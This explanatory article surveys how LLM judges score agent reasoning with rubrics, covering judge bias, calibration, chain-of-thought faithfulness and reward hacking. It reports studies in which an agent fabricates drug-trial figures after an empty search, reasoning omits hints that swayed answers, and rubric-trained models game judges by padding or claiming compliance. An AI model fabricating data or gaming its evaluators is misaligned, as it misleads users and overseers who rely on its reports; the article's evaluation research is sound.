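| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 59.2 |
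| People (average of the two groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 | not reported |

The best judges score about as well as people. On the coding traces, GPT-5.4 scored between the two human groups, which got 94.8 and 86.2. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because any label both groups agreed on became the correct answer.

Weaker judges fall much further behind on coding traces than on reports. Length may be one reason, but the traces also contain failed attempts, repairs and changing states, and the benchmark can't separate these causes. Criteria about tool use, which require checking each call against the tool's permitted inputs and the result it returned, are especially hard for some judges. The tool-use scores are imprecise, though, because the category has only about 92 criteria. If unsatisfied criteria are as common there as in the rest of the coding cases, only about 16 are unsatisfied,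 and one extra mistake on those would lower a judge's tool-use score by about 3 points.

Even on reports, logic is harder to judge than format. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 when judging format but 86.4 when judging logic. The researchers also removed criteria that depend on subjective preference, so scoring "analytical thinking depth" from 0 to 10 is probably harder than anything in RuVerBench.

Concrete descriptions of each score seem to help. Dong and colleagues used rubrics that give an observable behaviour for each score from 0 to 2. Three psychologists scored 100 agent traces without seeing the judge's scores, and they agreed exactly with the judge on 91.8% of 1,080 rubric items. However, this is raw agreement, which would be high even for a careless judge if most items deserved the same score.

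Judges with similar accuracy make mostly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding traces. If overlap means the percentage of cases both judges got wrong out of all cases either got wrong, independent errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7%, so the judges share more errors than they would by chance.

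A judge's strictness also changes with the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding traces, where it often treated optional steps as required, but permissive on reports. Telling judges to be stricter can help or hurt, depending on the judge. In a test on a fifth of the coding cases, a strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

### Severity and halo

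In research on human examiners, severity is a judge's tendency to score lower than a reference standard, and leniency is the opposite. An agent that deserves an 8 on the Tongji scale falls below "Excellent" if the judge scores it a point too low. If different judges score different agents, severity can also change the ranking.

Halo is harder to detect, because agents that reason well may also decide well. To separate halo from this real correlation, researchers need several judges to score the same work. They then estimate each judge's expected score on each dimension from the overall quality of the work, the judge's severity and the dimension's difficulty. The difference between the actual and expected scores is the residual.

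Suppose the expected scores for a trace are 6 for logic, 7 for decisions and 5 for tools, and one judge gives 8, 9 and 7, so all three residuals are +2. If this judge's residuals tend to rise and fall together from trace to trace, that suggests a halo effect. The same pattern would appear if the judge had good reasons to rate certain traces higher, so the method rules out the most obvious alternative explanation but not all of them.

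Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, calculated expected scores with a many-facet Rasch model:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that the judge gives level k. The other terms are the quality of the work (θ), the judge's severity (α), the difficulty of the dimension (δ), an adjustment for the repeat run (ρ) and the difficulty of reaching level k (τₖ).

### The essay audit

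Sunkavalli's audit, from August 2026, tested 12 language models as judges of 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 are practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The exam's rubric, which resembles the Tongji one, has five equally weighted dimensions worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 are English essays that two trained people had each scored. Every model scored every essay three times, except for one model that its provider withdrew before the English part.

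On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe model's, on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 models correlated about equally well with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, so an evaluator who chose a judge by correlation alone wouldn't notice how lenient or severe it was.

The English essays allow a comparison with trained raters. Sunkavalli measured halo on two of the four sets, which have scores for separate traits.

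| | Language models | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the most lenient and most severe, as a share of the score range | 15–33% | 0.7–1.0% |
| Halo (average correlation of residuals), first set | 0.07–0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Halo, second set | 0.27–0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The first row exaggerates the contrast, because severity will usually spread more widely among 11 models than between two people. Allowing for this, the models' severity still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the people's. The people had also trained on a common standard, while the models had only the prompt.

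The models didn't show more halo than the people. An earlier comparison in the same audit had suggested they might, but it used the models' scores on Brazilian essays and people's scores on English ones. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the results depend heavily on which raters the calculation includes. The same people's halo was 0 to 0.26 with only human raters and 0.36 to 0.59 with the models included. With 11 models and two people, the estimated quality of an essay mostly reflects the models' scores, so people whose scores differ from the models' may appear to have more halo.

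The models' severity also varied with essay quality. On two of the four English sets, they were more severe on strong essays than on weak ones, but on another set they were more severe on weak essays, so subtracting the same number from every score can't correct the problem.

Essays are much shorter than agent traces and contain no tool calls, failed attempts or changing states. The models also had to answer within 100 tokens, which left little room to reason before scoring. The audit shows which faults to look for in a judge of traces, but its figures may not apply to one.

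*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports much better results for exam answers. Small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for the Brazilian essays. This is probably because the exam rubrics contained an official answer, which provided nearly all of the rubric's benefit. Scoring traces on narrow criteria is closer to grading these exam answers, while scoring them on broad dimensions such as analytical depth is closer to grading the essays.

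### What a reliability coefficient measures

Evaluators sometimes summarise a judge's consistency in one coefficient between 0 and 1. For repeated scoring of the same work, Sunkavalli uses

φ = V / (V + E/k),

where V is the variance between essays, E is the variance between repeated scores of one essay by one judge, and k is the number of repeats. The averages for the Brazilian essays are V = 13,716 and E = 1,877, so a single scoring has a φ of 0.88. If the essays differed half as much in standard deviation, V would fall to a quarter and φ to 0.65, although the judge would be just as consistent as before. Agents of similar quality can therefore make a good judge look unreliable.

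Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined another common coefficient, KR-20. It measures whether yes/no criteria tend to rank the responses consistently. For K criteria with an average correlation of r, it is approximately

Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten criteria was known in advance. The average correlation between criteria was 0.098, which gives an internal consistency of 0.98/1.882 = 0.52. On the 180 answers for which Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts, KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct labels. A KR-20 of 0.52 on this test is therefore not a sign of a mediocre judge, since a perfect judge would score about the same.

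Zhu then simulated a judge with the same error rate, 4.72%, and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Errors that affect several criteria in the same response can even raise KR-20, because they make the verdicts agree more with one another. A judge with a strong halo effect could therefore appear more reliable.

Error rates against known labels are more useful. As a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer as present, and 0.1% of those present as missing. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a designer would know which to rewrite first.

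### Verdicts that follow the wording of the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without seeing the response. On criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench, its balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the responses. The judge more often gave a negative verdict on longer criteria and on those with words such as "not" and "fails".

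This predictability doesn't prove that the judge ignores the response, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and this may be clear from their wording. For example, responses will usually fail a criterion that demands a specific drug and its correct dose, even with a perfect judge.

The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, the judge assessed two responses against the same criterion, one written to satisfy it and the other to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7%, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave both responses the same verdict in 44.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, 25% and 50%.

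In the second test, they kept the response the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Most often, the judge failed the response on both versions of the criterion. This isn't always a mistake, since a response that mentions no dose satisfies neither "states the correct dose" nor "states an incorrect dose".

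The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and old model, and another small model wrote the test responses and the reversed criteria. The results are therefore weak evidence about current judges, but the method takes little enough effort to use on any rubric. For the Tongji agent, a designer could delete the call about opening hours from a trace and check whether the score for information gathering falls.

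### Separate calls

Judging several criteria in one call saves money, but the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the call, even when the response stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference".

Judging several criteria in one call can make a judge much less accurate on long traces. Peng and colleagues compared single-criterion calls with larger batches for six judges, using a fifth of RuVerBench. On the research reports, batches of two to four criteria changed balanced accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On the coding traces, every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. Kimi K2.6 lost 31.3 points with four, which would leave it close to chance.

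Judging one criterion at a time, rather than the whole rubric at once, makes less difference for short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared the two methods using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of exam answers, chatbot replies, dialogues and essays. The rubrics had about five criteria per text on average. Only four of the 27 differences in accuracy were statistically significant. Two favoured judging the whole rubric at once, by 5.9 and 6.1 points on learners' essays, and two favoured judging criteria separately, by 4.5 and 5.3 points.

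The method still affected individual verdicts. On a tenth of the texts, the two methods agreed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points less often than two identical whole-rubric runs did, depending on the judge. The changes corrected verdicts about as often as they introduced errors.

In Sunkavalli's audit, scoring each dimension in a separate call also reduced the median halo across six inexpensive judges from 0.31 to 0.16, although one judge didn't improve. Five separate calls per trace would therefore be a sensible default for the Tongji rubric.

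Separate calls cost less than their number suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch made 4.9 times as many requests with separate calls, but the cost for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash rose only about 1.8 times, because most of it came from the judges' output. Input would account for more of the cost with long traces. A designer can limit this by putting the trace before the criterion in the prompt, so the provider can reuse the stored trace at a lower price.

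### Repeated votes and shuffled order

Another approach is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is right with probability p, the majority of k calls (k odd) is right with probability

P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k calls. With p = 0.7, three votes raise the probability to 0.78, five to 0.84 and nine to 0.90. With p = 0.3, they lower it to 0.22, 0.16 and 0.10. Voting strengthens whatever the judge tends to answer, even when that answer is wrong.

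This explains why the gains level off on RuVerBench. On the coding traces, three votes improved the six judges by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most of the benefit came within the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It tended to be wrong on 19.8% of the criteria, where a single call was right 10.5% of the time and a majority vote of five calls only 4.4%.

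The order of the criteria can also influence a judge. For MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues shuffle the rubric's dimensions and sub-dimensions five times and average the scores. Three people rated their agreement with the scores from 0 to 2, and their average rating rose from 1.24 for a single unshuffled run to 1.43 for the shuffled and averaged runs. Averaging five runs might have produced some or all of this improvement even without shuffling.

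### Mixed panels

Votes from different models should help more than repeated votes from one model if the models make different mistakes. Their errors on RuVerBench overlap only modestly, which suggests that combining models might help somewhat, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated calls to the same judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested panels that took the median verdict of their three judges, and in some tests they added a fourth model that returns only probabilities. No panel was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. That is a demanding standard, because an evaluator needs human labels to know which judge is best.

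The panels failed largely because the judges shared errors. In 84 cases selected because the fourth model was confidently wrong, the other three gave the same answer as it did in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of these cases were disputable, since the human raters had disagreed about them. But on most of the sets with graded scores, all four models also gave lower scores than people on average, so combining the models couldn't remove that bias.

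### Calibration on human labels

Calibration corrects for a judge's severity. People score a sample of the work, and the evaluator uses the differences between their scores and the judge's to adjust the rest. On the Brazilian essays, the typical error (the root mean square difference from the human score) was 191 points without correction. Subtracting each judge's average offset reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the gain came from the first 10. The remaining error is large because the judges disagree with people about particular essays as well as about the general level of the scores.

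With a pass mark of 600 points, one of the most severe judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which reduced the total share of wrong decisions from about 57% to about 26%.

Calibration also goes out of date when the judge model changes. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points on average. After every update, an evaluator can rescore 20 fixed essays with both versions, which would usually detect a shift of that size.

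For yes/no criteria, the correction uses the judge's error rates. Let s be the share of satisfied criteria that the judge passes and f the share of unsatisfied ones that it wrongly passes. If the true pass rate is π, the judge's pass rate is q = sπ + f(1 − π), so

π = (q − f) / (s − f).

With s = 0.95, f = 0.40 and an observed pass rate of 80%, the corrected rate is 0.40/0.55 = 73%. If f is only 0.20 for another agent because its false claims are easier to spot, the same observed rate gives a corrected rate of 0.60/0.75 = 80%. Using the first agent's error rates for both agents would give 73% for both.

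*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) examines this problem mathematically and concludes that a judge's error rates on one agent can't in general be applied to another. It recommends having people check a random sample of the traces being evaluated, and reporting a range of possible ranks when the evidence doesn't settle the order. The method still needs testing with live judges.

For the Tongji study, experts could score 30 of the 500 simulated days from each model. If the differences between the judge's scores and the experts' had a standard deviation of 1 point, the correction for each model would have a standard error of 1/√30, or about 0.18 points. The corrected gap between two models would then have a standard error of about 0.26 points. The best and worst models were 0.39 points apart, so even that comparison would remain uncertain. Scoring 200 days per model would reduce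 the standard error of the gap to 0.10 points, which is small enough to separate the best model from the worst but not the top two, which scored 7.63 and 7.62.

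## What a score based on the written trace can miss

Even a judge that applies a rubric without error can only score what the trace contains. The written reasoning, the process that produced the answer and the quality of the result are separate things. Software logs the tool calls and their results, but the rest of the process is computation inside the model. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

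### Sound reasoning and right answers

Four versions of the museum plan show how a rubric score and an outcome test can agree or disagree.

| Reasoning | Result | What happened | Rubric score | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | The agent looked up the hours and scheduled the visit within them | High | Pass |
| Sound | Wrong | The agent did the same, but the museum's website was out of date | High | Fail |
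| Unsound | Right | The agent assumed that the museum opened late, and that day it did | Low, if the judge notices the assumption | Pass |
| Unsound | Wrong | The agent made the same assumption, but the museum had closed at 5 | Low, if the judge notices the assumption | Fail |

The agent with the out-of-date source was unlucky, and the one that guessed the hours correctly was lucky. Luck should even out over many tasks. If an agent's reasoning keeps scoring high while its plans keep failing, the rubric or the outcome test is probably faulty.

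Scoring with the table also assumes that the written reasoning produced the plan. The model may instead have chosen the visit first and written a justification afterwards, and the same text would get the same score either way.

### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

To test whether written reasoning omits an influence, researchers need to know what the influence was, so they plant one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

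The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended on the kind of hint and on how Young measured acknowledgement. The last column shows the results of a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to three other model judges.

| Hint | Answers influenced | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, second method |
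|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points when the hint is an expert's opinion, probably because a model's reasoning can mention the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason its answer changed. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

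Young also cites an earlier test with the same six types of hint, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's own test, and Young suggests the rate was higher partly because the hints were more explicit. No single percentage describes how faithful a model is, but both tests found many omissions.

The score also depends on which text the judge sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' thinking, the text they generate before replying, with their replies. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, keywords about the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the reply. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. A judge that reads only the reply would miss most of these influences.

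### When long visible work is good evidence

A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, so omissions from its written reasoning on such questions may not carry over to longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes a related argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR compares the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out step by step, to a scratchpad that helps with planning and with remembering intermediate results. A chain of thought can be informative without recording every influence on the answer.

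An agent that has to combine opening hours, travel times and prices over 15 steps will probably write down many of the results it needs later. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output. A trace can pass both checks and still not be faithful. But an omission doesn't make the rest of the trace false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness.

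Even when a model needs written reasoning to solve a task, that reasoning can be incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On difficult medical diagnoses that required written reasoning, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned it. A long trace is therefore better evidence that the agent worked through the steps in it than that nothing else affected the decision.

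### Fabricated figures in a drug comparison

The tool log is more dependable than the written reasoning because the agent doesn't write it. A case that Lau and colleagues describe in BankerToolBench shows why the judge needs to compare the two. A GPT-5.4 agent had to prepare a presentation comparing several drugs, including eblasakimab from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, with footnotes that named the clinical trials and cited sources such as company filings.

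The agent wrote that it needed a firmer source for eblasakimab so it wouldn't rely on memory alone. It queried a database for the company's available filings, and the call succeeded but returned an empty list. The agent then wrote a program to build the slides and typed specific trial results for the drug into the code. It could have left the cells blank, reported that the data were missing or searched elsewhere.

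Lau and colleagues call these results fabricated. The trace shows that the agent had no source for them, though some may have come from the model's training data and be correct. A banker looking at the slides would see a full table of precise figures, and the agent's messages, read alone, make it look careful about its sources. To find the problem, a judge has to compare the empty search result with the figures in the code.

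The table applies the Tongji dimensions to this run.

| Dimension | If the judge doesn't check tool outputs | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Every cell is filled, so the gathering looks complete | The search found nothing, which leaves a critical gap |
| Analysis | The comparison looks thorough | It may still look thorough, but part of it has no support |
| Logic | The conclusions follow from the figures | Some premises have no support, which rules out the top band |
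| Decisions | There is no visible conflict to resolve | The agent filled a gap that it should have reported |
| Tools | The agent looked for a source in a sensible way | The same, because the fault came after the calls |

If the judge gives information gathering a 2 and every other dimension an 8, the average is still 6.8. Lowering logic and decisions to 3 as well brings it to 4.8. A gate for fabricated data would make the result depend less on how many dimensions the judge marks down.

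Unsupported figures of this kind accounted for 13% of the failures that Lau and colleagues classified for GPT-5.4, and for 10.5% to 25.3% across the nine models. They used a language model to look for the earliest clear mistake in each failed run, so these percentages don't measure how many runs contained fabrication. A run with a coding error followed by invented data would count as a coding failure.

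### Judging each step by the evidence available at the time

A judge that has read the whole trace may credit an early guess because a later search confirmed it. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in SeekBench, a benchmark for agents that answer questions by searching. The judge gets the question, one reasoning step and the search results the agent had at that point. It splits the step into factual claims and counts the step as grounded only if every claim has a passage that directly supports it.

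In the museum plan, the claim "the museum is open at 6" would be ungrounded if the agent made it before looking up the hours, even if a later search confirmed it.

The grounding score for a set of traces is

Q = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ gᵢₜ,

where N is the number of traces, Tᵢ is the number of reasoning steps in trace i, and gᵢₜ is 1 if step t is grounded and 0 if not. A trace with one grounded step out of four contributes 0.25, however long its steps are.

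Three experts labelled 190 traces to develop the method, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied it to 28,493 traces from agents based on a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The version given a few worked examples in its prompt had a grounding score of only 0.27, but this was higher than that of any agent trained by reinforcement learning. Search-R1, one of the trained agents, scored 0.08 on grounding but gave better answers than the version with worked examples, scoring 39.3% against 36.0% on overlap with the reference answers.

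The rule also counts a step as ungrounded if it makes no factual claim, such as "next I will look up the winner", so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 73% of the steps contained invented facts. This probably explains much of why planning steps scored below 0.2 for every agent. A rubric that uses this method should leave steps without factual claims out of the average.

The evidence itself did predict accuracy. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with clear and sufficient evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. Question difficulty may explain some of this gap, because agents are more likely both to find evidence and to answer correctly when a question is easy.

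One of Shao and colleagues' examples shows that a judge's reference answer needs checking too. An agent had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It found a page naming Jack Dee as the winner in 2001, wrote that it needed to clarify which series the question meant, searched further and answered "Jack Dee". The correct answer was Paddy Doherty, who won in 2011, when Channel 5 first broadcast the show. The researchers present "Jack Dee" as a correct answer reached through ungrounded reasoning, although the agent was right to doubt which series the question meant.

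### Investigation and verdicts in web agents

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) scores investigation, reasoning and verdict separately. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, has 750 tasks in which an agent moderates Reddit posts, reviews Wikipedia edits or handles orders in an online shop. The first page often suggests the wrong verdict, and the decisive evidence is on other pages. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the customer's order history.

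The investigation score is the share of required pages that the agent visited. A model judge with a list of the relevant facts scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. The verdict scores 1 if it is the best action, 0.8 if it is an acceptable alternative and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested eight models on a sample of 115 tasks. The table shows average scores across all eight models for some kinds of task, with five to seven tasks of each kind.

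| Kind of task | Investigation | Reasoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit: checking facts in text and images | 58.3% | 1.5% | 64.2% |
| Reddit: judging a post by its author's history | 27.1% | 5.0% | 70.8% |
| Reddit: checking a claim against its source | 75.0% | 37.5% | 40.4% |
| Wikipedia: spotting editors who act together | 28.9% | 30.9% | 10.2% |
| Shop: spotting customers who return used goods | 53.1% | 36.2% | 73.5% |

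In the first two rows, the agents mostly reached acceptable verdicts without citing the facts that justified them. On source checking, they visited most of the required pages but often chose the wrong action.

In the published results, verdicts score higher than reasoning in 21 of 24 combinations of model and website, although the count in the paper's text is 22. This comparison makes the reasoning look somewhat worse than it is, because the scores aren't on the same scale. An agent can guess a verdict from a short list and get partial credit for a near miss, but specific facts are harder to guess.

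The investigation scores can also overstate how much the agents investigated. On Wikipedia they were around 30%, mostly because the page that loaded automatically counted as one of the three or four required pages. The agents rarely opened the others. A Tongji judge could make the same mistake by giving credit for information that was already in the task.

Better information gathering doesn't always lead to better decisions. Hints about where to look raised the average investigation score by 16.0 points in the shop and 3.2 on Wikipedia. Verdicts improved by 11.4 points in the shop but not at all on Wikipedia. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers took the better of two kinds of hint for each result.

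Sakib and colleagues also searched the reasoning for names, numbers and links that were neither in the reference facts nor on any page the agent had visited. They found such details in 12.6% of 2,424 runs. A program can run this check with little compute for any agent with a complete log, though simple text matching may flag a correct paraphrase.

### Displaying reasoning to earn marks

An agent can also earn marks by displaying the features a rubric describes, even if they have no effect on its plan. The top Tongji band for decisions requires alternatives, so the agent might list two restaurants it would never choose. It might also warn of rain without changing the route, or run extra searches and ignore the results.

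The Tongji agent's prescribed stages make this more likely, because any model that follows them will show alternatives. The reasoning scores may therefore partly measure how well each model follows instructions, which could help explain why all four were close.

Longer reasoning may also earn more marks, as the correlations in ResearchRubrics suggest. It gives a model more chances to mention a fact on the judge's list. In Sakib and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 and Mistral Large wrote the longest reasoning and had the highest reasoning scores, about 36% on average across the three websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-lowest reasoning score, 29%, but the highest verdict score, 62%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.1 and 53% for Mistral Large.

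The length of a trace doesn't indicate its faithfulness either. In Young's test, OLMo-3-7B-Think produced the longest reasoning, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9% of influential hints. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens.

### Models trained on rubric scores

Training makes these problems worse, because the model learns whatever raises its score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. They compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

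At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the training judge had started to count as met since the last check, and calculated

X = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ,

where the sums cover those criteria and rₖ is 1 if all three panel members reject criterion k. If the new criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the panel rejects only the second, X is 0.3. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, X rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

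The weak judge often credited compound criteria the answer only partly met, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted text that was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often.

Part of the problem remained even with a better judge. In medicine, after the model was trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when comparing the answers without the rubric. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

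The decline was likely due to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% covered errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether giving more weight to errors would have prevented the decline.

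*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar pattern in medical consultations, where training on a rubric raised coverage by 5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. The decline showed up only on criteria that weren't used in training. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some dimensions got worse as the total rose, and that models favoured the dimensions with the most criteria. Here the model learns to exploit compensation, because gains on some dimensions outweigh losses on others in the total.

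*OPD Before RL* reports that trained models earned credit by stating that their answers were correct or met the rubric. Scores fell when the researchers told the judge not to reward such claims alone. For 41.2% of prompts at one point in training, all eight answers got full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

Training on rubric scores doesn't always lead models to game the rubric. When Lau and colleagues trained two Qwen 3 models on 80 BankerToolBench tasks, scores on 20 other tasks rose from 1% to as much as 13% for the smaller model and from 3% to as much as 14% for the larger one. The researchers inspected the runs and found no sign of gaming. The judge could open the files and look up data itself, which may have made gaming harder. But the scores were still low, and gaming might appear only after longer training.

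### Known facts, outcome tests and planted errors

Evaluators can check a reasoning score against facts they already know. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) does this with 243 tasks about American electricity markets. Three model judges see the full trace and the expert answer, and the final score is the median of theirs. They score the approach, the answer and the sources separately to catch what the paper calls "lucky hallucinations", in which an agent invents data and happens to reach the right number. Such an agent loses marks for its approach.

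Knowing the right answer helps a judge find mistakes, but it may also make the judge lenient about the reasoning behind a correct answer. An evaluator could test for this by having the judge score the approach once with the expert answer and once without it.

Outcome tests measure whether better scores come with better results. For code, a program can run the agent's work. For open-ended answers, evaluators can use criteria that the developer never trained on, or have judges compare answers without a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check during training in which, every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score answers to new kinds of prompts. If the gap between their scores widens, the model is probably learning what the training judge favors. The people in the Tongji study are invented, so they have no real outcomes, but planners could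 compare their simulated days as a group with movement data from a district where such data are available.

Evaluators can test whether the score responds to the reasoning by planting errors, like the faults Mohammadi planted in the customer-support runs described earlier. For the museum agent, an evaluator could empty the result of the call about opening hours, rather than delete the call, and leave the agent's text unchanged. If the scores for information and logic don't fall, the judge is probably relying on the agent's account instead of the log.

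A variation is to give the agent a task it can't complete. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes benchmarks of such tasks. If no tool contains the museum's hours, the rubric should score an agent that reports it couldn't find them above one that guesses confidently. Evaluators can also change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the simulated worker's name, and see whether the plan changes. This can reveal an influence that is missing from the written reasoning.

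The opposite test adds text that only looks like reasoning. The evaluator inserts two irrelevant alternatives and a generic warning about risk into a finished trace, without changing the plan. If this raises the scores of 30 traces by an average of 0.4 points, padding could account for the whole 0.39-point gap between the best and worst Tongji models.

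## Comparing models by their rubric scores

The four models in the Tongji study got nearly the same scores for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that their framework "works effectively across diverse model configurations". The table also gives the judge's scores for each model's finished days and a calculated score for how closely the simulated movements match data from about 150,000 phone users.

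| Model | Reasoning | Finished days, judge's score | Match with phone data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLAMA-2-13B | 7.63 ± 1.05 | 7.54 ± 1.03 | 8.90 ± 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7.62 ± 0.78 | 7.61 ± 0.80 | 9.10 ± 0.42 |
| GLM-4-9B | 7.55 ± 1.11 | 7.45 ± 1.07 | 8.70 ± 0.45 |
| Bloom-7B1 | 7.24 ± 0.83 | 7.22 ± 0.91 | 8.50 ± 0.48 |

### Why the scores might be so close

The models may reason about equally well. A weak model and a strong one may also produce traces that look alike because the framework takes every model through the same five stages and its training includes worked examples of reasoning from larger models. The score bands may be too coarse to separate the models, or the judge may give about 7.5 to most traces that look competent.

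The judge's two columns give the last explanation some support. The rubrics for reasoning and for finished days have different dimensions and bands, yet each model's two averages are within 0.10 points of each other, and the spreads nearly match. A judge that scored everything on one general impression would produce this pattern, but so would good reasoning that led to good days. Bloom also came last on the match with phone data, which doesn't depend on the judge. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because with four models the same one would come last on both measures a quarter of the time by chance.

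The judge can give low scores. When the researchers replaced GLM-4-9B's five stages with direct generation, the score for the finished days fell to 4.27, and it fell even lower without the map tool. But these were drastic changes, and the published results cover the finished days, not the reasoning, so they don't show whether the judge would notice a subtler fault in a trace.

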